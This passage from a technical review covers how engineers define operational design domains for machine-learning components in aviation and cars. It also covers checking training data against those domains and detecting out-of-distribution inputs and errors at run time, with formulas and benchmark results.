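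The method was applied to PYCASX, an experimental collision-avoidance system with vertical and horizontal networks like those described earlier. The operational domain covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, speeds up to 600 knots, and climbs or descents of up to 5,000 feet per minute. It excludes bad weather and requires both aircraft to broadcast their positions by radio.

The researchers derived the vertical network's ODD from this OD by keeping only the conditions that matter to the network's function. They left out latitude and longitude. They also left out absolute altitude, because the network only needs the difference in height between the two aircraft. They calculated the limit for this difference from the OD. If one aircraft climbs and the other descends, each at 5,000 feet per minute, they can close a gap of 10,000 feet in the 60 seconds that the system looks ahead, so the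 range is ±10,000 feet. The horizontal network's ODD limits the distance between the aircraft to 122,000 feet, which is about the combined distance that two aircraft cover in 60 seconds when flying towards each other at 600 knots each.

The flight rules have no numerical range, but they stayed in the ODD because they influence how pilots fly and therefore which encounters appear in the data.

The researchers then looked for conditions that matter to the component but were missing from the OD. They examined the sensors, drew a diagram of everything involved in an encounter, and searched an existing dataset. From the diagram, they identified the pilot's reaction time as a missing condition. They set it to zero, as earlier studies had done, and assumed that GPS positions were exact. Neither assumption is realistic for a certified system, but reviewers can see both in the table.

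Each of the two finished ODDs has 16 attributes. The MLEAP consortium, a European research project on approving machine learning, had previously described the same kind of system with six. Its version does not specify the type of aircraft, so it would allow helicopters. It also omits units, so its values can be misread. Werner and colleagues give its top speed as 1,200 feet per minute, or about 12 knots, but the consortium presumably meant feet per second, or about 711 knots.

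They also fault the six-parameter version for omitting the distributions that EASA requires. Their own table gives distributions only for parameters with a single fixed value, because the others depend on data they had not yet collected. They judged that the method fully met eight of the eleven EASA requirements they checked and partly met the other three.

A more serious limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the table format cannot express dependencies, such as a speed range that changes with the flight rules. It can only list the widest range for each parameter. Because EASA wants dependencies recorded in the OD, a developer would have to document them separately.

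Tracing the ranges to data is as important here as it is for the welds, because a network trained on the single-speed horizontal tables described earlier would cover very little of this ODD.

In the last step, the developers choose the network's inputs, which are usually far fewer than the parameters in the ODD. The existing dataset for the vertical network has only four attributes per encounter. The network receives no information about aircraft type or the pilot's reaction time, so it cannot account for changes in either. Something outside the network has to make sure they stay within the ODD.

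### Sorting data around the boundary

Kaakai and colleagues start from the data a component may encounter and examine how each kind relates to the ODD. They divide the ODD's parameters into three groups. *Environmental* parameters, such as air temperature, are external to the product, and *operational* parameters, such as pitch angle, are internal to it. *System health* parameters cover whether the component must still work after a failure, such as that of a sensor. These are easy to overlook if the ODD describes only the surroundings.

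One example is a component that works during take-off. Its operational design domain (ODD) covers speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little data on take-offs below sea level to train a model, so the model's ODD starts at 0 feet. The ordinary software in the component therefore has to detect take-offs below sea level and avoid passing their inputs to the model.

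| Category | Meaning | Example for the take-off model |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain and correct | An ordinary take-off within both ranges |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that can occur | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that cannot occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
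| Outlier | Outside the domain | Any altitude below sea level |
| Inlier | Inside the domain only because of a processing error | 20,000 feet, wrongly scaled to 2,000 |
| Novelty | Inside the stated ranges, but only because a parameter is missing | A Mach number in unusually warm air, if temperature is not a parameter |

Novelty can occur when engineers leave out a relevant parameter, such as temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft at the same true airspeed has a lower Mach number on a hot day. If the engineers collected all their data in cool weather and left out temperature, the model may respond as if the aircraft were flying more slowly than it is. Both inputs are well within their ranges, so a range check would not detect the problem.

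An ODD can also be too narrow. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the ODD ends at Mach 0.4, the component would treat such a take-off as an outlier, although the designers may have just forgotten this type of aircraft. They then have to choose between excluding cargo aircraft and extending the ODD to Mach 0.5.

For each category, Kaakai and colleagues list possible effects, requirements and protections. Developers can detect edge cases by monitoring for extreme values, and inliers by comparing the input with an independent source. They may have no way to detect novelty at run time, because an engineer who knew which quantity to monitor would already have made it a parameter. The best protection is a thorough search for parameters during development, followed by analysis of data from service.

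The categories come from the industry group that is writing ED-324. When the paper appeared, practitioners were trying them on collision avoidance and other applications, but it reports no measured results. According to the paper, validation depends largely on agreement within the group and, eventually, endorsement by regulators.

### Learning the domain from recordings

Christensen and colleagues propose calculating the ODD from data engineers have already recorded. They define an ODD as a space of parameters, a set of conditions that determine which points in the space belong to the ODD, and a function that turns a point, plus noise, into an output. Their method replaces the set of conditions with a single threshold on a score called *affinity*.

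Every distinct recording from inside the domain becomes an *anchor point*. An anchor gives nearby conditions a local affinity between 0 and 1 that falls with distance along a bell curve. For one parameter, the local affinity of a condition x to an anchor aᵢ is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − aᵢ)² / 2vᵢ)

where vᵢ sets the width of the curve. With several parameters, each has its own width, and the terms in the exponent add up. The overall affinity combines all m anchors:

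α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − αₘ(x))

If two anchors each give a condition an affinity of 0.6, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, and a third such anchor raises it to about 0.94. Several nearby recordings therefore give a higher total than a single one, but the total never exceeds 1. A condition belongs to the ODD if its total affinity reaches the threshold ζ.

The widths follow from the spacing of the recordings. Let dᵢ be the distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour along one parameter, and D the median distance between nearest neighbours in the whole dataset. Then

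vᵢ = (κ − λ) · exp(−dᵢ/D) + λ, with κ = (sD)² and s = √(ln m)

The small constant λ only keeps the width from getting too close to zero. For 1,000 anchors, s is about 2.6. An anchor whose neighbour is one median gap away gets a width of about 1.6 gaps, while one whose neighbour is five gaps away gets a width of about 0.2 gaps. Isolated recordings therefore add very little to the domain, which is the cautious choice.

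Two more steps fix the boundary. If engineers have examples known to lie outside the domain, the program finds the anchor that contributes most to an example's affinity and narrows that anchor's curve. It repeats this until every such example scores below a set limit. It then uses held-out recordings to choose the threshold ζ. For a budget of 10 per cent, it sets ζ so that a future recording of the same kind has at most a 10 per cent chance of being wrongly excluded.

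The first tests of the kernel method used artificial domains of known shape, such as a ring and a banana. They compared it with a simple alternative, the *convex hull*, which is the smallest region without dents that encloses all the data. Each method's score is the overlap between its estimated region and the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the banana, the kernel method scored 0.78 and the hull 0.34. On the ring, their scores were almost equal.

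The method was never the best of the seven that the researchers compared for ranking points as inside or outside, though on the two-dimensional shapes its score was within 0.016 of the best on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers still favour it because it gives the same result regardless of the order of the data and does not need a second neural network, which would itself have to be certified.

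The threshold is crucial, particularly when there are many parameters. In a test with five parameters and an uncalibrated threshold of 0.5, the method accepted 86 per cent of the points outside the true domain. With calibrated thresholds, it accepted at most 7 per cent of outside points in each domain tested, including the one with five parameters.

The larger trial used simplified vertical and horizontal collision-avoidance systems, with 622,110 and 385,925 anchors. More than 99 per cent of the points the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But at the calibrated threshold, it accepted only 59 per cent of the points inside the vertical domain and 46 per cent of those inside the horizontal one. Large parts of both domains had no recorded data, and the method does not extend the ODD into those regions.

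In another test, the researchers removed a dangerous region in which the aircraft were within 300 feet vertically and 8 seconds of their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55 per cent of the points in this region. The kernel method accepted 4 per cent, and about half a per cent after it had received examples from the region.

These results show that the method can follow the shape of a dataset, including undocumented dependencies, but not that the conditions inside that shape are safe. Christensen and colleagues note that the ODD includes dangerous conditions that appear in the recordings and excludes harmless ones that don't. They have not tested what happens when recordings are mislabelled or when conditions change between development and service.

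It is also uncertain whether a regulator would accept an ODD of this kind on its own. Werner and colleagues find EASA's guidance unclear on whether developers may derive the ODD from collected data, and they derived theirs from the system's requirements. Christensen and colleagues present their method as a supplement to expert judgement.

The two kinds of ODD are probably most useful when compared. If part of the experts' domain contains no recordings, the developer can collect more data or narrow the domain. Recordings outside the experts' domain mean that either the recordings are faulty or the experts forgot something, as with the cargo aircraft.

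### Checking the data against the domain

Developers check a dataset against the ODD for two properties. The dataset is *complete* if it covers all the conditions in the domain, and *representative* if those conditions appear in it about as often as they will in operation.

To check completeness, a developer can divide each parameter into bands and count the examples in every combination. The weld competition's dataset has 22,753 images of three seams. Five bands each for brightness, blur, rotation and shift give 625 combinations per seam, or 1,875 in total, with an average of about 12 images per combination.

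However, only about 500 of the images show defective welds. Even if each came from a different combination, about 1,375 of the 1,875 combinations, or 73 per cent, would contain no defective weld. The developer would have no direct evidence about the most dangerous error in those conditions. With ten bands per parameter instead of five, there would be 30,000 combinations, more than the total number of images.

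Software testers often require only that every *pair* of values be covered. In the weld example there are 210 pairs, counting the seams, and as few as 25 well-chosen images can include them all. Developers can produce such images by altering real ones. This check would catch a network that fails on dim, rotated welds, but it could miss one that fails only on welds that are dim, rotated and blurred.

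Near-duplicates, such as successive video frames, also inflate the counts. Christensen and colleagues therefore merge recordings that differ by less than the measuring equipment can resolve and keep the number of merged recordings as separate evidence of coverage.

A complete dataset can still give a wrong error rate if it is not representative. Suppose a network makes errors on 1 per cent of bright images and 5 per cent of dim ones. If 5 per cent of the test images are dim, the measured error rate is 1.2 per cent. If 30 per cent of the images in the factory are dim, the true rate is 2.2 per cent. Werner and colleagues want the ODD to include distributions because statistical claims about performance on new data assume that the new data have the same distribution as the old.

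The two properties conflict because a representative dataset contains few examples of rare conditions, which may be the dangerous ones. Developers can collect extra examples of these conditions for testing, as long as they correct for the true frequencies when they calculate an overall rate.

Counting can reveal gaps only in the parameters that the ODD lists. If the ODD omits obstruction, a dataset with no obstructed welds can still look complete. An ODD learned from data has a related problem, because the same data will always appear to cover it. A coverage check is informative only if the ODD was defined independently of the data being checked.

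For this reason, Werner and colleagues recommend that subject experts review the ODD independently and compare it with the relevant standards and additional datasets. In 2023, Kaakai and colleagues wrote that aviation standards did not yet contain a rigorous process for verifying coverage of an ODD, and they planned to develop one.

### Domains for general-purpose AI

The components discussed so far each have one narrow task. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes ODDs for general-purpose models as well, such as the language models behind chatbots. Khlaaf argues that evaluating the safety of such a model is intractable without a defined domain, because it has so many possible uses, each with its own risks. Aviation authorities do not certify "vehicles" in general, and Khlaaf sees no reason to begin by assessing a model for every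 conceivable task. Developers should instead assess the risks of each intended use separately.

Khlaaf's taxonomy replaces weather and traffic with five categories: the application, the people involved, the *vector* (the part of the system through which harm can arise), legally protected characteristics, and the assets at risk. Assessors go through the combinations and ask what could go wrong in each. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the application is health care, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. The hazard is a skin-cancer classifier that misses tumours in people with darker skin because its training images did not represent them.

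Khlaaf lists 17 applications, 8 types of people, 19 protected characteristics and 7 types of assets. Choosing one entry from each list gives 18,088 combinations, even without the vectors. Fixing the application reduces this to 1,064, which is a good practical reason to assess one application at a time.

The taxonomy works well for finding hazards, but it does not set a measurable boundary as the weld ODD does. An engineer can measure whether a weld is rotated by more than 10°, but not whether a request to a chatbot belongs to "productivity and education" or to "human health". A nursing student who asks about the maximum dose of a drug may be revising for an exam or about to treat a patient, and could use the same words in both cases.

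The organization that deploys a model can restrict its use more effectively than the company that trains it. For example, a hospital could limit a model to summarizing discharge letters of a certain length, in one language, from one department. Software can check these conditions, and testers can sample letters that meet them. The text of the letters would still vary in ways that no list of parameters captures, and the hospital would give up much of what makes a general-purpose model attractive.

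## Detecting out-of-distribution inputs

During operation, an ODD is useful only if the system can detect when the component has left it. Even inside the ODD, the component can receive an input unlike anything in its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains this with nested regions. The outermost region, W, contains everything the system could encounter. W contains the ODD, labelled C, which in turn contains M, the part that the model has learned. M has gaps, labelled B, where the learning went wrong.

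Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a car built for the European market.

| Region | Example | Cause of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | A Chinese traffic sign | The car is somewhere it was not designed for |
| Inside the ODD, outside M | A rare European sign with only a few training images | Too little data |
| Gap B inside M | A sign the model never learned, because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score | Poor learning |

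The car can meet both the rare sign and the unlearned sign on an ordinary European road in good weather, so a monitor that checked only ODD conditions would raise no alert for either. Hodge and colleagues call both signs OOD with respect to the model, but the term fits the rare sign better. If the training set contained plenty of images of the unlearned sign, the model is wrong about a familiar input, and a detector that looks for unfamiliar inputs may well miss it.

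Real datasets can also include data from outside the operational design domain (ODD). In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) worked with a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in the public dataset they used, or 64 per cent, were inside the ODD they had defined. They removed the other images before training. If they had kept them, many landings outside the ODD would have resembled the network's training data.

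### Kinds of shift and uncertainty

Operating data can differ from training data in several ways. Let x be an input, such as an image, and y its correct label.

In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but the correct label for each input, p(y|x), stays the same. This happens when a sign reader trained on daytime images operates at night. Other causes include a blurred camera, heavier fog than the designers expected, and driving a car designed for American roads in Britain. Software can also cause it, for example when one module sends a temperature in Celsius to another that expects Fahrenheit.

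In a *label shift*, the distribution of labels, p(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, roadworks signs might become more common in summer, or the authorities might introduce a new sign.

In a *concept shift*, the inputs stay the same but their correct labels change. If a country switched from miles to kilometres but kept its old speed-limit signs, a "50" sign would look the same but mean a lower speed. A detector that examines only the inputs therefore cannot find a concept shift.

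Hodge and colleagues call both label shifts and concept shifts *semantic shifts*. Researchers who build detectors mostly use the term for inputs from a class the model was not trained on. Any class the classifier assigns to such an input is wrong. The benchmarks below test how well detectors identify these inputs.

The earlier distinction between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty is related but separate. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but some aleatory uncertainty remains. EASA also counts an incomplete ODD definition as a source of epistemic uncertainty. If glare hides half a character so that it could be a B or an 8, the uncertainty is aleatory, and more images of glare will not restore the missing half.

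Hodge and colleagues associate epistemic uncertainty with semantic shifts and aleatory uncertainty with covariate shifts, which conflicts with EASA's definitions. Using a model trained on daytime images at night is a covariate shift, but training it on night-time images would largely remove the uncertainty, which makes the uncertainty epistemic. A more useful test for developers is whether more data would reduce the uncertainty.

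### What EASA asks for

EASA expects applicants to use one or more of three measures against inputs from outside the specified conditions:

- **Monitoring.** The system detects that an input is outside the component's ODD or the whole system's OD.
- **Continued function outside the ODD.** Other functions in the component take over from the model, so that the component still behaves as intended.
- **Safe operation outside the OD.** Here the system cannot perform its intended function at all, so alerts and procedures have to keep the operation safe.

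Suppose the sign reader's ODD excludes fog but the aircraft may taxi in it. In fog, the component could stop using the network and estimate the nearest sign from the aircraft's position on the airport map. At an airport with no map data, which is outside the OD, the system can only tell the pilots that it is unavailable.

Further objectives require the system to monitor its inputs, its outputs and the component's confidence in those outputs, and to record the results. The inputs must stay within the ODD "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". A single input can fall outside the range, but a change in distribution, such as far more night-time runs than the developer assumed, can be detected only over many inputs. Monitors therefore have to work on several time scales. Hodge and colleagues contrast a sudden lighting failure in a robot's warehouse with the gradual growth of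 plants around a farm robot. Slow changes like this call for retraining.

### Why images need more than range checks

If a component receives only a few sensor values, a program can compare each with its permitted range. Dario and colleagues did this for the aircraft's position and attitude, which they described with six numbers. For example, the distance to the runway had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles, and the roll angle within 10° of level. Engineers can review and verify such rules like any other software. But the rules depend on other sensors, such as satellite navigation, and cover only what those sensors measure. The dataset contained no weather information, so this monitor could not check for fog, which the ODD excluded.

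A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million values, each between 0 and 255. A photograph of a cat satisfies all three million ranges, as does a photograph of a runway. The two differ in how their values relate to one another, and nobody can write those relationships down as limits.

One compromise is to summarize each image in a few numbers and check those numbers. Dario and colleagues calculated each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and quantity of edges. They fitted a statistical distribution to each property in the training images and rejected any new image with an extreme value, such as one in the outermost 1 per cent.

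They then damaged 2,212 test images in five ways, at three strengths each. The results varied enormously:

- With medium defocus blur, the check caught every image on which the network made an error, but it did so by rejecting all the images.
- With light random noise, it rejected 99.8 per cent of the images, although the network handled about two thirds of those correctly.
- With medium "frosted" blur, it caught only about 16 per cent of the errors.

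This kind of check can detect some covariate shifts but is less suited to semantic shifts. A well-exposed photograph of a motorway might have much the same brightness and edges as one of a runway, so telling them apart requires a method that responds to the content of the image.

### Six ways to score an input

Most detectors calculate a score S(x) for each input and accept the input if the score reaches a threshold λ. The score is often calculated from the outputs of the network's last two layers. In a network that classifies images, the next-to-last layer produces *features*, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that summarize the image. The last layer turns the features into one number per class, called a *logit*. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

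**Maximum softmax probability** is the simple baseline, which dates from 2016. The softmax function converts the logits f₁ to f_K into values that add up to 1, and the score is the largest of them:

S(x) = maxₖ exp(fₖ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the score is 0.94. A low score means that no class receives a high probability. The method relies on unfamiliar inputs getting low scores, but networks often give them high scores.

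**The energy score** uses only the denominator of the softmax:

S(x) = log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

The energy score for the same logits is 4.07. Adding 10 to all three logits would raise it to 14.07 but leave the softmax score at 0.94, because the softmax score depends only on the differences between logits. The energy score therefore also reflects how strongly the network responds to an image. This helps if familiar images cause stronger responses, which is usual but not guaranteed.

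**The Mahalanobis distance** compares features instead of logits. The developer calculates the average features μ_c of each class in the training data, and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around these averages. For an input with features z, the score is

S(x) = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The matrix corrects for the usual spread of each feature. If two features vary independently, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance in the first feature but only 0.25 in the second. The formula treats each class as an ellipsoidal cloud of points, but real features may not have that shape.

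**The nearest-neighbour distance** avoids that assumption. The detector keeps the features of the training images, usually scaled to the same length, and measures how far the new input is from the k-th closest of them:

S(x) = −‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Using the k-th neighbour instead of the closest prevents one odd training image from making a strange input look familiar. However, the aircraft or car has to store the features and search them for every frame.

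**Ensembles** consist of several networks, trained separately for the same task. If p₁ to p_M are their softmax outputs and p̄ is the average, a common measure of their disagreement is

D(x) = H(p̄) − (H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)) / M

where H is the entropy, which is zero for a certain answer and highest when all classes are equally likely. Suppose two networks both give B and 8 a probability of one half. The average is equally undecided, so D is zero. If one network is certain of B and the other of 8, the average is the same as before, but D is log 2, or about 0.69. The networks agree about the glare-damaged sign, where the doubt is aleatory, and disagree where their training left them free to differ, which suggests epistemic doubt. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles insufficient for most safety-critical use at run time, and suitable only for verification and for systems with low integrity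 levels.

**Reconstruction error** does not need the original network. The developer trains an *autoencoder*, a second network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. If xᵢ are the n original pixel values and x̂ᵢ the rebuilt ones, the error is

R(x) = ((x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²) / n

An autoencoder trained only on taxiway images should reconstruct other images poorly. But it can also reconstruct an unfamiliar image well if the image is simple, such as a plain grey image of fog. Detectors based on D or R accept an input if the value is low.

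Reading the network's own features or logits saves computation, but the detector then misses whatever features the network fails to capture. An autoencoder is more independent, but it is a second learned component that needs its own assurance and, as Christensen and colleagues point out, even its own ODD. Researchers designed most of these methods for networks that classify whole images, and according to Dario and colleagues, very few exist for networks that must also locate an object, such as a runway.

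### Thresholds and measures

As with the ODD learned from recordings, a developer can set the threshold λ without any unfamiliar examples, for instance so that 5 per cent of held-out familiar images score below it. This fixes the rate of false alarms, as long as the operating data resemble those images, but not the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch. To estimate that share, the developer has to choose some unfamiliar images to test, and the estimate depends heavily on which ones are chosen.

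The two usual measures of a detector come from varying its threshold, λ. As λ rises, the detector catches more unfamiliar images but also rejects more familiar ones. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots one rate against the other, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50 per cent, and a perfect detector gives 100 per cent.

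AUROC averages over all thresholds, including impractical ones. The *false-positive rate at 95 per cent detection*, or FPR95, describes a single threshold. The tester sets λ so that the detector catches 95 per cent of the unfamiliar images, then measures the share of familiar images it rejects, where lower is better. Some papers reverse the roles and report the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts when it accepts 95 per cent of the familiar ones, so readers need to check which version a paper uses. The widely used OpenOOD benchmark treats unfamiliar images as the ones to detect.

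Hodge and colleagues recommend that a safety requirement specify both rates, as in "a false-positive rate of X% at a true-positive rate of Y%", rather than just a "robust" detector.

### Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026

OpenOOD tests detectors on networks that classify everyday photographs. In its largest version, the familiar images come from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, and the unfamiliar images show objects outside those classes. The unfamiliar images are either *near*, meaning they resemble the familiar classes (SSB-hard and NINCO), or *far*, meaning they differ more (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O).

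*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports the following averages for a ResNet-50, a common network for images. The first three detectors are older baselines. SCALE is a newer method that adjusts the network's internal values before scoring. The paper's own bounding-box method groups similar training images and records the lowest and highest value of each internal feature in each group. It then counts how many features of a new image are out of range, which makes it a range check on the network's features instead of the pixels.

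| Detector | AUROC, near | FPR95, near | AUROC, far | FPR95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0% | 65.7% | 85.2% | 51.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4% | 85.5% | 74.3% | 62.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 71.1% | 70.9% | 90.2% | 34.1% |
| SCALE | 81.4% | 59.8% | 96.5% | 16.5% |
| Bounding boxes, averaged over classes | 78.6% | 66.2% | 95.1% | 22.4% |

Detectors have become good at identifying far out-of-distribution images, but near ones are still hard to detect. To catch 95 per cent of near images, even SCALE, the best detector in the table, would also reject about 60 per cent of familiar images.

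The ranking also depends on the data and the network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, nearest neighbour beats SCALE on near images by 90.6 to 84.8 per cent. ASH, a method related to SCALE, scores 95.7 per cent on far images with the ResNet-50. With a vision transformer, a different type of network, ASH scores 51.6 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing, while the Mahalanobis distance improves from 74.3 to 92.6 per cent. A developer therefore can't rely on a published score unless it was measured on a very similar network.

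Other detectors use vision-language models, which are trained on images paired with text. Such a detector can compare an image with the names of the known classes and with *negative* texts that describe other things. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 96.7 per cent and an FPR95 of 18.2 per cent on Textures, with ImageNet-1K as the familiar set. On NINCO, the figures are 84.2 and 60.9 per cent. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the detector separates handwritten digits perfectly, but its FPR95 is 37.3 per cent on the similar images of CIFAR-100. Vision-language models are trained on far more than the familiar set, so part of their advantage may be that their training data already included the "unfamiliar" objects.

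Improving detection of far out-of-distribution images can worsen detection of near ones. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests a variant of the softmax score that compares an image with the centre of each class. On the ImageNet benchmarks, the variant is much better at detecting far images, especially those in Textures, but consistently worse on SSB-hard, which contains near images.

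The way a network is trained also affects how well detectors work. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with different methods. Detection improved with network accuracy up to 76.2 per cent, the accuracy of the standard version, then became slightly worse as accuracy rose further. Many developers assume that a more accurate network always makes unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. One reason for the decline is that some modern training methods, such as blending two training images into one, squeeze the features and logits into a narrower range, so that familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. No detector was best for every network. If a developer retrains a network to make it more accurate, the old test results for its detector no longer apply.

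None of these benchmarks contains taxiway signs or runways. Their unfamiliar images mostly show new kinds of objects, whereas an aircraft camera is more likely to encounter dirt, glare and fog. The scores are better evidence of the relative difficulty of near and far images than of how a particular detector would perform in a cockpit.

### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common OOD inputs are, which does not affect AUROC or FPR95. Suppose that 1 frame in 10,000 is OOD, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of OOD frames and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the others. In a million frames, it catches 95 of the 100 OOD frames and raises 49,995 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 530 is correct.

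In general, if π is the share of OOD frames, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of correct alarms = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

At ten frames a second, the detector would raise about 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. Pilots would soon ignore it or switch it off. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 ordinary frames without lowering the detection rate.

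The 5 per cent assumed in this example is also optimistic. At SCALE's rates from the table, about 1 alarm in 1,740 would be correct for far images, and about 1 in 6,300 for near images.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only after the detector flags several consecutive frames. If frames were independent, a detector that flags 5 per cent of in-distribution frames and 95 per cent of out-of-distribution (OOD) frames would flag three consecutive in-distribution frames with a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, and three consecutive OOD frames 86 per cent of the time. But a patch of wet tarmac that causes the detector to flag one frame wrongly will probably affect the next two as well, so the reduction in false alarms is smaller than this calculation suggests. Waiting for three frames also delays the response.

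A developer usually does not know π either, and Krumpl and colleagues treat it as unknown in their problem description. It can also change quickly. For example, a mud splash on the lens could make every frame OOD for the rest of the flight. Nearly all alarms may then be correct, even if almost none are in normal operation. How many false alarms a system can tolerate depends on its response to an alarm, which might range from hiding a label on a map to abandoning a landing.

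### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Even a perfect OOD detector might not prevent many failures, because a network can also make errors on familiar inputs. It may misread a sign on a clear day, yet read another correctly in its first snowfall. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety. In their experiments, ranking monitors by how well they detected OOD inputs did not identify the one that best detected errors.

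Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, doubt that softmax and distance scores measure unfamiliarity. A softmax score shows whether the network is unsure which known class to choose, and a distance score shows whether the input's features are unusual. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it images of dogs. The network could separate cats from vehicles without learning what separates cats from dogs, so the features of the two animals overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7 per cent, little better than chance.

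Better formulas may not solve this. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. It still could not separate the harder sets cleanly, even with this information, which no real detector would have. They also found that the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average when it used only the most informative combinations of features. But the combinations that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, and a developer does not know in advance which kind of unfamiliar image will turn up. This explains why near images are so difficult, though it matters less for far images, on which benchmark scores are high.

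OOD is also hard to define. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls OOD detection "often a misnomer" because it is generally unclear which distribution an input should be compared with. A finite training set never covers every possible image, so every new frame is unfamiliar to some degree. The paper proposes defining OOD relative to the whole training setup, including the data and the type of model.

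An alternative to detecting out-of-distribution inputs is to predict the model's errors directly. Guérin and colleagues call this *out-of-model-scope* detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs it handles correctly. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, also holds that a good monitor rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar. The monitor may use the same scoring method as an out-of-distribution detector, but it is tested on how well it separates wrong predictions from correct ones. The data used to build it sometimes changes too, since Guérin and colleagues found that leaving out training examples the network got wrong improved monitors.

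Dario and colleagues compared the approaches on the runway network. They used the range check on position and attitude as an ODD monitor, the check on four image properties as an OOD monitor, and a bounding-box method as an error monitor. The error monitor rejected outputs whose logits fell outside boxes enclosing the logits from correct detections in the training images. The network made an error on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 undamaged test images. The table gives their results as shares.

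| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of all errors caught | Share of rejected images with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
| Error | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would catch the same share of errors as the share of images it rejected. The OOD monitor did barely better than random rejection, which supports the objection. The error monitor caught as many errors while rejecting about half as many images. Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they also rejected correctly handled images amounting to 31 per cent of all images. The network was still wrong on about 18 per cent of the images that passed. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, and conclude that the loss of availability is too high for safety-critical use.

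On damaged images, the result was reversed. With strong random noise, the network failed on 82 per cent of the images. The OOD monitor rejected all of them. The error monitor caught only 6 per cent of the errors, because the noise had disturbed the internal values it relied on. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend running the ODD and OOD monitors before the network and the error monitor after it.

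Another argument for OOD detection is that developers lack evidence of how a component performs outside the conditions they tested. Unfamiliar inputs are not necessarily dangerous, and Hodge and colleagues criticize researchers who equate the two. But they also point out that a safety case is valid only under the operating conditions assumed in it. If the sign reader works in snow but nobody has tested it there, rejecting its output discards a correct reading, while accepting it means trusting the reader without evidence. An error monitor does not solve this problem, because its developers can measure its performance only on inputs whose correct answers they know.

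*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) identifies the meaningful internal features on which the network's output depends. It proposes discarding the output if these features are absent for a new image, even if the image looks normal and passes the other checks. This check addresses the objection more directly than a distance does. But it still depends on having identified the right features, and a network might detect all of them and combine them wrongly.

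A monitor with an excellent overall score for predicting errors could also miss the few that lead to accidents. Dario and colleagues counted an image as an error if the network's box around the runway overlapped the true one by less than 70 per cent. Their results count a slightly misplaced box three miles from the runway the same as a similar mistake just before touchdown, although the first leaves time for a correction and the second may not. A monitor with a modest score could still be valuable if it caught the errors that lead to accidents. Hodge and colleagues note that most research on OOD data examines only the component and does not follow the effects through the system.

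## Identifying failure modes

A monitor can flag an unfamiliar input, but engineers also need to know what a wrong output would do to the aircraft or car. They therefore compile the list of failure modes and means of detection that EASA requires under SA-01-6. A useful entry also records the cause of the failure, so that engineers can try to remove it. It includes the effect on the system and its severity, so that they can decide how much effort to spend on the failure.

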